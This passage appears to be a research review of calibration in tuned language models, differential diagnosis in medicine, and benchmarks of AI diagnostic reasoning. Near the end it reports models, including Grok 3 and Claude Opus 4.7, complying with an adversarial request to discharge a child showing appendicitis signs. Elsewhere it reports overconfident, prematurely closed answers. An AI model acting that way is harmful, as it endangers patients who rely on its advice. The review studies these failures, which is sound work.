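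Their counts don't support that conclusion. For Llama-3-8B, confident errors rose from 18 to 637 with the template but only to 108 without it, so 15% of the increase remained. The share was 34% for Qwen3-8B and 51% for Mistral-7B. The measure may also favour chat-style answers. It averages over every token, so an answer inside a long, predictable sentence can score higher than a bare name.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that question phrasing affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version, which was well calibrated on individual phrasings.

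Other measurements also show that tuning tends to damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. They argue that a model can calibrate its answers only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each one. That is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, which would explain why even base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned first.

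Preference tuning seems to harm calibration more than SFT does, but it is not the only stage that harms it. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the DPO version was the worst calibrated of the four versions compared, and further fine-tuning repaired much of the damage. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy more than SFT did, but left models overconfident. SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of question. This matches the same-data comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*.

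Losing variety also makes errors harder to detect. Researchers can often spot a doubtful answer by asking several times and checking whether the answers agree. Huang and colleagues took questions that tuned models had got confidently wrong and asked them ten more times. They found that 68.4% of these errors were rigid, meaning that the model repeated the same false answer. They also scored how well disagreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Base models scored 0.78 and tuned models scored 0.51. A user who asked the tuned assistant about the abdominal pain several times could easily mistake its consistency for evidence that the answer was right.

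#### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Probabilistic miscalibration is easier to test, because the prompt contains the correct probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose among options with stated probabilities, 200 times for each set. When the probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, the same split as in the running case, GPT-4o chose the first option 98% of the time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

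The error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they match exactly and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. Across five tasks, eight prompts for one choice at a time had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, including prompts with a warning about the model's bias or steps for a sampling procedure. Two prompts for a description of the whole distribution in one response had errors of 0.03.

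Raising the temperature wouldn't solve the problem. On some tasks, the leading option was more than a million times as likely as the next. Recovering a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, but GPT-4o users can set it no higher than 2.

Tuning made sampling worse in all three model families where Jang and colleagues could compare a base model with its tuned version. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as SFT without RLHF, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. The base models weren't good samplers either, each failing on two of the five tasks.

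In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. DPO accounted for about 44% of the increase, slightly more than SFT's 41%. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be responsible, because a version of Qwen with much more pretraining on code and no instruction tuning had a lower error than the original base model (0.168 versus 0.203).

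The near-perfect descriptions are less impressive because the prompts stated the target probabilities, which the model could repeat. A better test is whether a model can describe a distribution it hasn't been given.

#### The range of valid answers

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from US opinion surveys. The model answered each question as 100 different people, defined by characteristics such as age, income and political party. The test concerns distributional miscalibration, because the right target is the spread of real opinion. In a smaller set of 100 person-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57% of the pairs.

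The combined answers had an error of 0.46 compared with the real survey results. Asking for the whole distribution in one response reduced the error to 0.22. GPT-4o could describe the public's range of views much better than it could reproduce it, though its descriptions were still far from exact. The test didn't include a base model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much tuning contributed.

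If diagnosis works the same way, an assistant that always answers "appendicitis" might still give probabilities close to 50/30/20 when asked how likely each possible diagnosis is. But surveys measure opinions that people have already written about at length, and an assistant could know how those opinions are distributed without knowing how likely a kidney stone is in a particular patient.

#### Knowing when to answer

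Metacognitive miscalibration matters most when an assistant should ask a question or recommend a test before giving a diagnosis. Hu and colleagues cite research in which language models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification. They recommend testing models on pairs of similar cases, one with enough information for a diagnosis and one without, to see whether the models respond differently.

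There is little evidence on how tuning affects this ability. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tested whether models could judge how hard a mathematics problem was before they began to reason about it. After SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model, the estimates scored 0.526 on average, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. But the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show what that first round of tuning did.

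### When a hedge is a fault

Hedging can make a correct answer less useful. Someone who asks for the capital of France should get "Paris", not "Paris, but I'm not entirely sure". Raters who mark down the hedged response are giving sensible feedback. The order proposed by Fein and colleagues also places a direct correct answer above a hedged one.

But that ranking depends on the outcome. In the running case, a doctor who said "It's definitely appendicitis" would be right half the time, and in those cases the answer would rank above a careful one, even though the evidence supported only 50% either way. A single outcome can't show whether a hedge was appropriate, so a fair score has to average over many cases in which the advice was equally uncertain.

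Hedging every answer is a different fault. A disclaimer is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an assistant is right half the time and hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. A hedged answer is then twice as likely to be wrong as right. If the assistant hedged on everything, a hedged answer would be right half the time, so the reader would learn nothing from the disclaimer. A training reward that simply favoured uncertain wording could produce this result, which is why the needless hedges after Fein and colleagues' correction matter.

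Hu and colleagues consider the objection that some overconfidence is useful because people often want the single best answer and may find hedging evasive. They reply that a model can have reliable confidence without the assistant displaying it. A developer could, for example, use that confidence to decide when to consult a human expert. That is a good reason to train calibrated models, but it doesn't help the patient in the chat unless the assistant also mentions the kidney stone.

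Zhou and colleagues suggest that assistants express uncertainty without being asked and use plain statements only when they are confident. Readers could then also learn something from the absence of a hedge. Naming specific alternatives is less likely to become an empty habit, because the relevant ones differ from case to case. For example, "It could also be a kidney stone" would be useful for this patient but absurd for someone with a sprained ankle. An assistant could still list remote possibilities to avoid blame, so raters and reward models would have to judge whether each alternative was likely or serious enough to mention.

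## How physicians build and use a differential diagnosis

As standard practice, physicians draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the possible diagnoses that deserve attention. The list helps them choose sensibly what to test for and what to treat while they are still unsure.

### From the patient's story to a ranked list

Physicians first condense the patient's story into a short statement of the problem, such as "new fever with pain in the lower right abdomen", and then think of possible diagnoses that fit it. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* describes this second step as mainly fast pattern recognition, in which physicians match the patient to their mental models of diseases. They then compare the possible diagnoses more slowly, which can change how they see the findings and bring new diagnoses to mind.

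Physicians rank the candidates by probability and, separately, by the harm of missing them. A condition that could kill the patient overnight may deserve a test at 2% probability before a less dangerous one at 30%. One checklist, described in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, begins with "must-not-miss" diagnoses.

In the running case, an inflamed appendix can burst, and a stone that blocks an infected kidney is also an emergency. The physician cannot rank the remaining 20%, "something else", by harm without first deciding what it includes. For a woman who could be pregnant, it would include an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding.

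### How a test result changes the list

To tell the candidate diagnoses apart, the physician needs a test whose result is much more likely with some than with others. Suppose that blood appears in the urine of 85% of patients with a kidney stone, but only 20% of those with appendicitis or any other candidate diagnosis. To update the probabilities using Bayes' rule, the physician multiplies each diagnosis's starting probability by the probability of the result if that diagnosis is true, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

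| Diagnosis | Before the test | Probability of blood | Product | After, if blood is found | After, if no blood is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 50% | 0.20 | 0.100 | 25% | 66% |
| Kidney stone | 30% | 0.85 | 0.255 | 65% | 7% |
| Something else | 20% | 0.20 | 0.040 | 10% | 26% |

An adviser who had dropped the kidney stone from the list could not have made this update. The list would start at 71% for appendicitis and 29% for something else. Blood in the urine is equally likely with either, so the result would leave both figures unchanged. No finding can raise a probability of zero, but the test would have raised even a 1% probability for the stone to about 4%, and later findings could have raised it further.

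The calculation assumes that the patient has only one of the listed conditions. In *CLIMB*, a test of AI diagnosis, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out that patients often have several conditions at once, and that doctors can miss the second if they stop looking after finding the first. A confirmed kidney stone, for example, makes appendicitis less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### When to treat and when to stop testing

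The most probable diagnosis isn't always the one to treat. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment gains pB − (1 − p)H on average, which is positive when p is above the treatment threshold:

Pₜ = 1 / (1 + B/H)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that this formula applies when no further diagnostic information is available. If an operation does four times as much good for a patient with appendicitis as it does harm to one without, the threshold is 20%. After blood is found in the urine, the probability of appendicitis is 25%. A surgeon who had to decide at once should therefore operate, even though a kidney stone is more than twice as likely. A patient who minded a needless operation twice as much would have a threshold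 of 33% and should wait.

A physician can usually order another test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, define two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the physician neither tests nor treats. Above the upper one, the physician treats without testing. Between the two, the physician tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

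Both thresholds depend on the test. Imagine a scan that detects 95% of appendicitis cases and correctly clears 95% of other patients, and whose own risks amount to a twentieth of the harm of a needless operation. With that harm counted as 1 and the benefit of a needed operation as 4, scanning is better than doing nothing when

0.95 × 4p > 0.05(1 − p) + 0.05

which holds above about 3%. It is better than operating straight away when

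0.95(1 − p) − 0.05 > 0.05 × 4p

which holds below about 78%. At 25%, the patient should have the scan. A positive scan would raise appendicitis to 87% and a negative one would lower it to 2%. Both are outside the range, so another test of the same quality would not be worth its risks, and the physician can stop testing for appendicitis.

The urine test still matters if the scan is negative. If there was blood in the urine, the probability of a kidney stone would be 85% and the physician would treat a stone. If there wasn't, the probability would be 20% and the physician would look for something else.

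Physicians have not widely used the threshold model, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, because its results often seem implausibly far from the thresholds at which they act. One possible reason is that the formula double counts when the event that treatment is meant to prevent also defines the disease, as when a patient who has had a blood clot takes blood thinners to prevent another. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the diagnosis as certain and ask whether the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents.

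### What a hedge leaves out

A useful differential lists the possible conditions, how likely each one is, how much harm missing it could cause, and what evidence would distinguish them. A general disclaimer includes none of this, a percentage gives the likelihood of only one condition, and a passing mention of a kidney stone leaves out how to check for it.

A fuller answer to the patient could still be short: "Appendicitis is most likely, at about 50%, and it can burst if untreated. A kidney stone is about 30% likely and is dangerous if the kidney is infected. You need to be examined today, and a urine test would help tell them apart." A complete answer would also name the most serious conditions in the remaining 20%.

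### Premature closure as a cause of error

Ely, Kaldjian and D'Alessandro listed 202 patients with a diagnostic error. The most common complaint was abdominal pain, which 27 of them had. Abdominal pain is also a common reason to see a doctor, so this count doesn't show that it is unusually hard to diagnose.

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that physicians settle on a diagnosis too early, an error called premature closure. It reviewed 100 diagnostic errors, 90 of which involved injury, including 33 deaths. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, and system problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

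Every case in the review was an error, so we can't tell how often physicians stop considering alternatives and turn out to be right. Knowing the outcome can also distort a reviewer's judgement. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to identify biases in eight written cases. The physicians reported 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a correct one. They showed almost no agreement about which biases were present.

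Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous finding that pointed to the wrong disease. For example, one patient with liver cirrhosis had a history of prostate cancer. The students' average accuracy score was 0.27 without a misleading finding, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. Students also read faster when the misleading finding came early, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49, as we would expect if they made up their minds and paid less attention to the rest.

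In a reply, *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) argues that much of this could be ordinary Bayesian reasoning. To the students, the misleading finding was more evidence, so it should have made the wrong disease seem more likely. Norman accepts that this doesn't explain why the position of the finding mattered. But the difference in accuracy between early and late findings was not statistically significant, so the best evidence for premature closure is the reduced reading time. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students may instead have read on mainly to confirm their first idea. Students were also instructed to work quickly and told that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

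Premature closure therefore probably contributes to diagnostic errors, but nobody knows how many it causes. Researchers also disagree about its cause. Al Essa and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish similar diseases, but Graber and colleagues rarely found inadequate knowledge. The cause affects the remedy, because reminding physicians to consider alternatives won't help those who can't think of the right one or can't tell it from the others.

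### Whether checklists and reminders help

Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors*, propose a general checklist for thinking through a case, a list of possible diagnoses for each complaint, and a list of common pitfalls. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes the general checklist as including steps such as generating initial hypotheses and pausing to reflect. During the pause, physicians can imagine a future in which their current diagnosis has turned out to be wrong.

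*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared a reminder to consider alternatives with a list of diagnoses. Ninety medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Students who gave only a final diagnosis were right 49% of the time. Those who also had to write down and rank alternatives were right 53% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

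Other students received the same instruction and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. They were right 75% of the time when the list contained the correct diagnosis and 43% of the time when it didn't. Students without a list were right 49% of the time, not significantly more than the 43%. The list raised students' confidence by about 10 points on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not it contained the correct diagnosis. A list that omits the right answer can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate.

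The students who made their own lists included the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, so in at least 16% of cases they considered the right answer and rejected it. Physicians therefore need to weigh the diagnoses on a differential accurately, as well as list the right one.

General reminders have a weak record. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten cases with or without prompts to slow down, consider the opposite and think about the worst case. The prompted group solved 2.8 cases on average, compared with 3.1 for the other group. Only 76 of about 300 recruits gave usable answers, well short of the 168 planned, but the confidence interval makes a gain of more than about half a case unlikely. Doctors in separate interviews liked the prompts, and the researchers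 judged that the doctors' treatment plans became safer, even if the diagnosis did not always improve.

Cognitive reasoning tools seem to improve diagnostic accuracy a little. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) combined 26 controlled experiments and found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, which means the average person with a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. In an earlier review, Norman (2016) concluded that teaching people to recognize biases does not reduce errors, but that helping them reorganize their knowledge has small, consistent benefits.

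These results suggest that naming specific alternatives helps more than general advice to keep an open mind. For the patient with abdominal pain, "consider a kidney stone" is likely to be more useful than "consider other causes". But unlike a real adviser, the experimenters who wrote the successful checklists knew the correct diagnosis.

### The cost of a longer list

Students in the experiment by Kämmer and colleagues spent about three minutes on each case without a list of diagnoses, and around four with one. They did not order more tests when they had a list, but the tests were free and they already ordered about 24 of the 30 available. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about needless testing in a real hospital.

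If a physician tests for ten conditions that the patient doesn't have, and each test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each false alarm can lead to more tests or an unnecessary treatment. The patient may also spend days worrying about a disease that was never likely.

The testing threshold helps a physician decide which conditions to leave out. With the scan described above, a condition with a 1% probability would fall below the 3% threshold if treatment did four times as much good as harm. If treatment did 50 times as much good as harm, the threshold would fall to about 0.2% and the condition would be worth testing for. A physician can consider a remote possibility without mentioning it to the patient, whereas someone using an AI assistant sees every condition in the response.

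### Whether the method transfers to other fields

Intelligence agencies have a similar procedure, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts put the hypotheses in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks recommend the method, although researchers have rarely tested it.

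In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British analysts to work with or without the method. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the method identified it, compared with eight of the 24 who did not.

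The method did change how analysts worked. Of the 25 analysts who used it, 20 considered how well each piece of evidence distinguished between the hypotheses, compared with eight of the 25 who didn't use it. But only three of those who used it took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 in the other group.

The method has no step for starting probabilities, so it can lead an analyst to an unlikely diagnosis. Suppose the starting probabilities in the running case were 95% for appendicitis, 3% for a kidney stone and 2% for something else. Blood in the urine counts against appendicitis but not against a stone. An analyst who counted only the evidence against each diagnosis would therefore choose the stone, even though appendicitis would still be 87% likely by Bayes' rule.

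The experiment did not fully test whether considering alternatives helps. The scenario named all four tribes, and every analyst in the comparison group listed them, so the method could not bring a neglected hypothesis to mind. The comparison group was also told to compare the likelihood of all the hypotheses and explain why they rejected some. The result suggests that the table adds little to that simpler instruction.

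Other ways of organizing the evidence may work better. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that putting hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns may be more helpful. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* found that training analysts to organize information improved their probability judgements.

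In a legal memorandum, a lawyer may argue for the more likely reading of a statute, set out the opposing reading and predict which one a court would accept. Like a differential, the memorandum then includes the alternative and at least a rough estimate of its likelihood. The lawyer could also state what the client stands to lose if the court takes the other view. But a lawyer can't order a test to find out what an ambiguous statute means. A missing fact or a new ruling might settle the question, and until then the client may be able to choose a course of action safe under both readings.

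### When one answer is enough

Physicians don't need a list of diagnoses when a question has one established answer, or when all the possible causes require the same action, unless the difference could matter later. If two mild viral infections both call for rest and fluids, knowing which one the patient has won't change the treatment. One answer is also enough when the probability of the leading diagnosis is above the upper testing threshold and every serious alternative is below its own lower threshold.

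In an emergency, advice should start with what to do, before any list of possible diagnoses. Someone with severe abdominal pain who is close to fainting needs an ambulance, whatever the cause.

A differential can also be offered too early. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a patient who gave an AI model little context when asking about recurrent hand tremors. A detailed differential with interim advice scored 0.08 against physician-written criteria, while a reply that briefly mentioned possible causes, put a medical evaluation first and explained when to seek emergency care scored 0.75.

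## How well current models produce a differential diagnosis

Current AI models often include the right condition in a differential diagnosis, and in some studies they do so more often than physicians. Models do much worse when the whole list has to match an expert's, or when they have to identify missing information and ask for it. The findings seem to conflict mainly because the studies measure different things.

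### Why one study found failure rates above 80%

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, a model answered questions about the differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, and received more information along the way. Failure rates on the differential questions often exceeded 80%. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the stronger claim that every model failed more than 80% of the time on differentials but reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

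Models had to select all the answers that applied to each question. Medical students matched each written reply to the listed options, and a reply passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose the correct options in the running case were appendicitis, a kidney stone, diverticulitis and Crohn's disease. A model that left out only Crohn's disease, or that named all four and added migraine, would fail just as a model that named only appendicitis would.

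Under this rule, a model that is fairly accurate on individual options can still have a very high failure rate. If a question has ten options and a model classifies each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). A question that asks for a single final diagnosis gives the model fewer chances to make an error.

The study's accuracy figures look much better than its failure rates. Every model's overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. In a regression across all the models, accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. If models got just over 90% of final diagnoses right, their accuracy on differentials would be about 70%. More than 80% of differential answers failed, so 70% can't be the share that were fully correct, and the accuracy figures presumably include partial credit.

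The study's summary score supports this reading. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon, then divide the pentagon's area by the area for perfect accuracy. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the pentagon,

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Grok 4 scored 0.78. If d is its accuracy on differentials, its score could have been at most (3 + 2d)/5, even with perfect accuracy on the other four types. Its accuracy on differentials must therefore have been at least 0.45. An accuracy of 0.20 would have limited its score to 0.68.

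When answers could earn partial credit, differentials were still the models' weakest area, but the gap was much smaller than the headline suggests. A list could fail for being too long as well as too short, so the scores can't establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The study also didn't test physicians, so we don't know how many would have passed.

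The researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Models designed for reasoning still averaged 0.76 on the summary score, compared with 0.67 for the others, so turning those settings on might have improved the results. On the other hand, the cases are public, and some models may have seen them in training.

### Answering when information is missing

Handler and colleagues tested whether five models would abstain when none of the available answers was correct. They removed the correct option from 495 medical exam questions and mixed these with ordinary questions. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, but on average they still chose one of the wrong options about 70% of the time.

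This shows a strong tendency to answer, but not necessarily a failure to consider alternatives. A model could have considered the missing diagnosis and then picked the closest option available. The researchers didn't give the same questions to doctors.

The study also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians. In 181 of these, physicians had judged that the assistant needed more context but had seen no sign of danger. The rate at which models committed to an answer too early in these conversations ranged from 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1). When the missing context could have concealed an emergency, the rates were 5% to 36%.

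In the low-risk conversations, premature closure meant answering directly without seeking clarification. A response that listed five plausible causes but asked nothing would count as a failure, just like a response that named one. Counting it as a failure is reasonable if a clarifying question would have been more useful, and the earlier example of hand tremors shows that a detailed differential can be the wrong reply. But it means the 73% to 96% figures don't measure how often the models left out rival explanations.

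The standard prompt may also have raised the rates, because asking for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" may discourage questions. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels used in the main results, but it was also one of the models tested and had the lowest rate in these conversations. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which was also tested, agreed with it fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.69).

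Handler and colleagues then tried prompts that emphasized safety. For exam questions, they told models to abstain unless highly confident that one option was correct. For conversations, they told models to express uncertainty when lacking information and to recommend immediate care when the situation might be urgent. The table shows how often each model committed too early with the standard and safety prompts. The exam figures are for MedQA, one of the two question sets, and the last column covers 191 requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe advice.

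| Model | Exam questions with no correct option | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The safety prompt helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions but also got fewer of the ordinary questions right. The other four models lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy on average. In conversations that already contained enough information, the prompt didn't make models ask for clarification or recommend urgent care more often. The models could therefore show more restraint than they did by default, although they still made many of the same mistakes.

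One adversarial request, similar to the running case, described a 5-year-old with fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and several classic signs of appendicitis, then asked the model to write notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied even with the safety prompt. Some of their responses named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, but a correct diagnosis is of little use if the advice ignores how dangerous the condition is.

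### Gathering evidence as a case unfolds

Physicians often have to decide what to find out before they can narrow a differential. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested this skill in 32 models, using 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to detailed genetic results. In each round, a model requested information one item at a time, then gave a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

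The 32 models scored on average 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the differential. The differential was the weakest part for every model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored best overall. The scoring gave partial credit and allowed several extra diagnoses without penalty, so these results are better evidence that models' lists differ from experts' lists than the 80% failure rates are. They also fit the models' low coverage of physicians' differentials on VTC-Bench.

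However, no doctors took the test for comparison. One specialist wrote the cases and others reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that the differential was the most subjective part to score.

The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when genetic results could have changed the treatment. Models that gathered more information were more accurate overall (correlation 0.69). That doesn't prove that asking more would have helped, because a stronger model may be better at both choosing questions and interpreting the answers.

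The researchers also report anchoring, or holding on to an early impression. In 66% of cases where a model's first-round diagnosis wasn't fully correct, its last-round diagnosis wasn't either. But 51% of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round were no longer fully correct in the last. In most of these cases, the model had the right broad disease but not the exact subtype the last round required. Some of the apparent anchoring may therefore reflect the harder question in the last round.

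An AI model checked 1,008 records of other models' written reasoning and found errors in 8.8% of them. The most common were search satisficing (ending the search once one plausible explanation turns up), premature closure and anchoring. Unless many such errors don't show up in the written reasoning, they are too rare to explain most of the wrong answers.

Kesmen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model's first impressions influence its diagnosis. Their benchmark, CLIMB, uses simulated patients who each have one to four conditions. A model can ask up to 20 questions and then has to name all the conditions. The six models tested included GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. No model found the exact set in more than 10% of cases from either of the two data sources. Even with the full record, the best result was 26%.

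In one experiment, the researchers created patients with two equally severe conditions and opened the conversation with symptoms of one. GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other. In another experiment, the opening included either two symptoms that only the first condition could cause or two that both conditions could cause. The model found the second condition 37% of the time with the symptoms specific to the first and 51% of the time with the shared symptoms. Each patient's record stayed the same, so the opening must have caused the difference.

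Asking more questions did not solve the problem. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 keep asking until it reached 20 questions, it found an average of only 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. Most of the diagnoses it added were wrong.

A correct CLIMB answer lists only conditions the patient has, whereas a differential lists possible conditions, most of which will turn out to be absent. If the patient with abdominal pain has only appendicitis, a model that also lists a kidney stone fails the exact-set test. GPT-5.6 found the exact answer for only 18% to 27% of patients with a single condition. One reason for such low scores is that models often named the right condition but added wrong ones. CLIMB shows that models can overlook a second condition, but its scoring would also penalize a model for listing sensible alternatives.

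### Comparisons with doctors

Models look much better when judged by whether their list contains the right diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, and two experienced physicians each wrote differentials using the information available at three points. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

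| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest when patients first arrived and the least information was available. In Mass General Brigham's press release, by contrast, Rao describes models as struggling at the open-ended start of a case. The two accounts may both be right, because a list that would fail the all-or-nothing test could still contain the right diagnosis, and the two studies used different models and cases.

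Brodeur and colleagues also gave an earlier version, o1-preview, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The first diagnosis on its list was correct in 52% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 78%. When the first diagnosis was wrong, the rest of the list included the correct one about 55% of the time, so a reader who saw only the first diagnosis would have missed it.

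The alternatives were less useful for rare genetic diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues tested seven models on 5,213 published cases in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The best model, again o1-preview, put the right disease first in 23.6% of cases and among its top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser, a specialized program that compares a patient's features with known diseases, reached 35.5% and 58.5%. When the top answer was wrong, the next nine contained the right disease 17% of the time for o1-preview and 36% of the time for Exomiser. The cases came as lists of standardized medical terms, which suits Exomiser, and the models are now old. Still, a long list from a general model isn't always the best source of alternatives.

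In the emergency study, a list's score depended on how close it came to the one true diagnosis, so a list could do well with one right answer and several poor ones. The two scorers agreed only 54% of the time, though the same uncertainty applied to most models and physicians. The comparison also involved only two physicians at one hospital.

In the same study, physicians also rated how well responses to 20 teaching cases explained their reasoning, including the differential. The model received a perfect score for 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for experienced physicians. But it was not significantly better than physicians at including the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, of which it listed a median of 92%.

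The researchers also asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test, using five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. Its estimates varied much less than the clinicians'. For a case of suspected heart disease, its estimates after the test were also considerably more accurate. This is encouraging because a differential needs sensible probabilities as well as the right diagnoses, but five cases are too few to show whether a model would be well calibrated across a whole list.

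Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* welcomed the study but saw limits. Gustavo Carneiro said the emergency task was to give a second opinion from text, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing said the study did not examine which patients the model failed, so the average could hide poor advice for a particular group.

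In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-4o's responses in everyday use at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. The clinics relied mainly on clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. Clinicians could press a button to get feedback on their notes, and the prompt included a specific question about the differential diagnosis.

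A panel of physicians examined 1,469 consultations and judged that 83% of the responses considered alternatives well, 15% did so incompletely, and 1.6% had major gaps or were misleading. In one of the worst responses, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. As the running case shows, this omission could mean missing an ectopic pregnancy.

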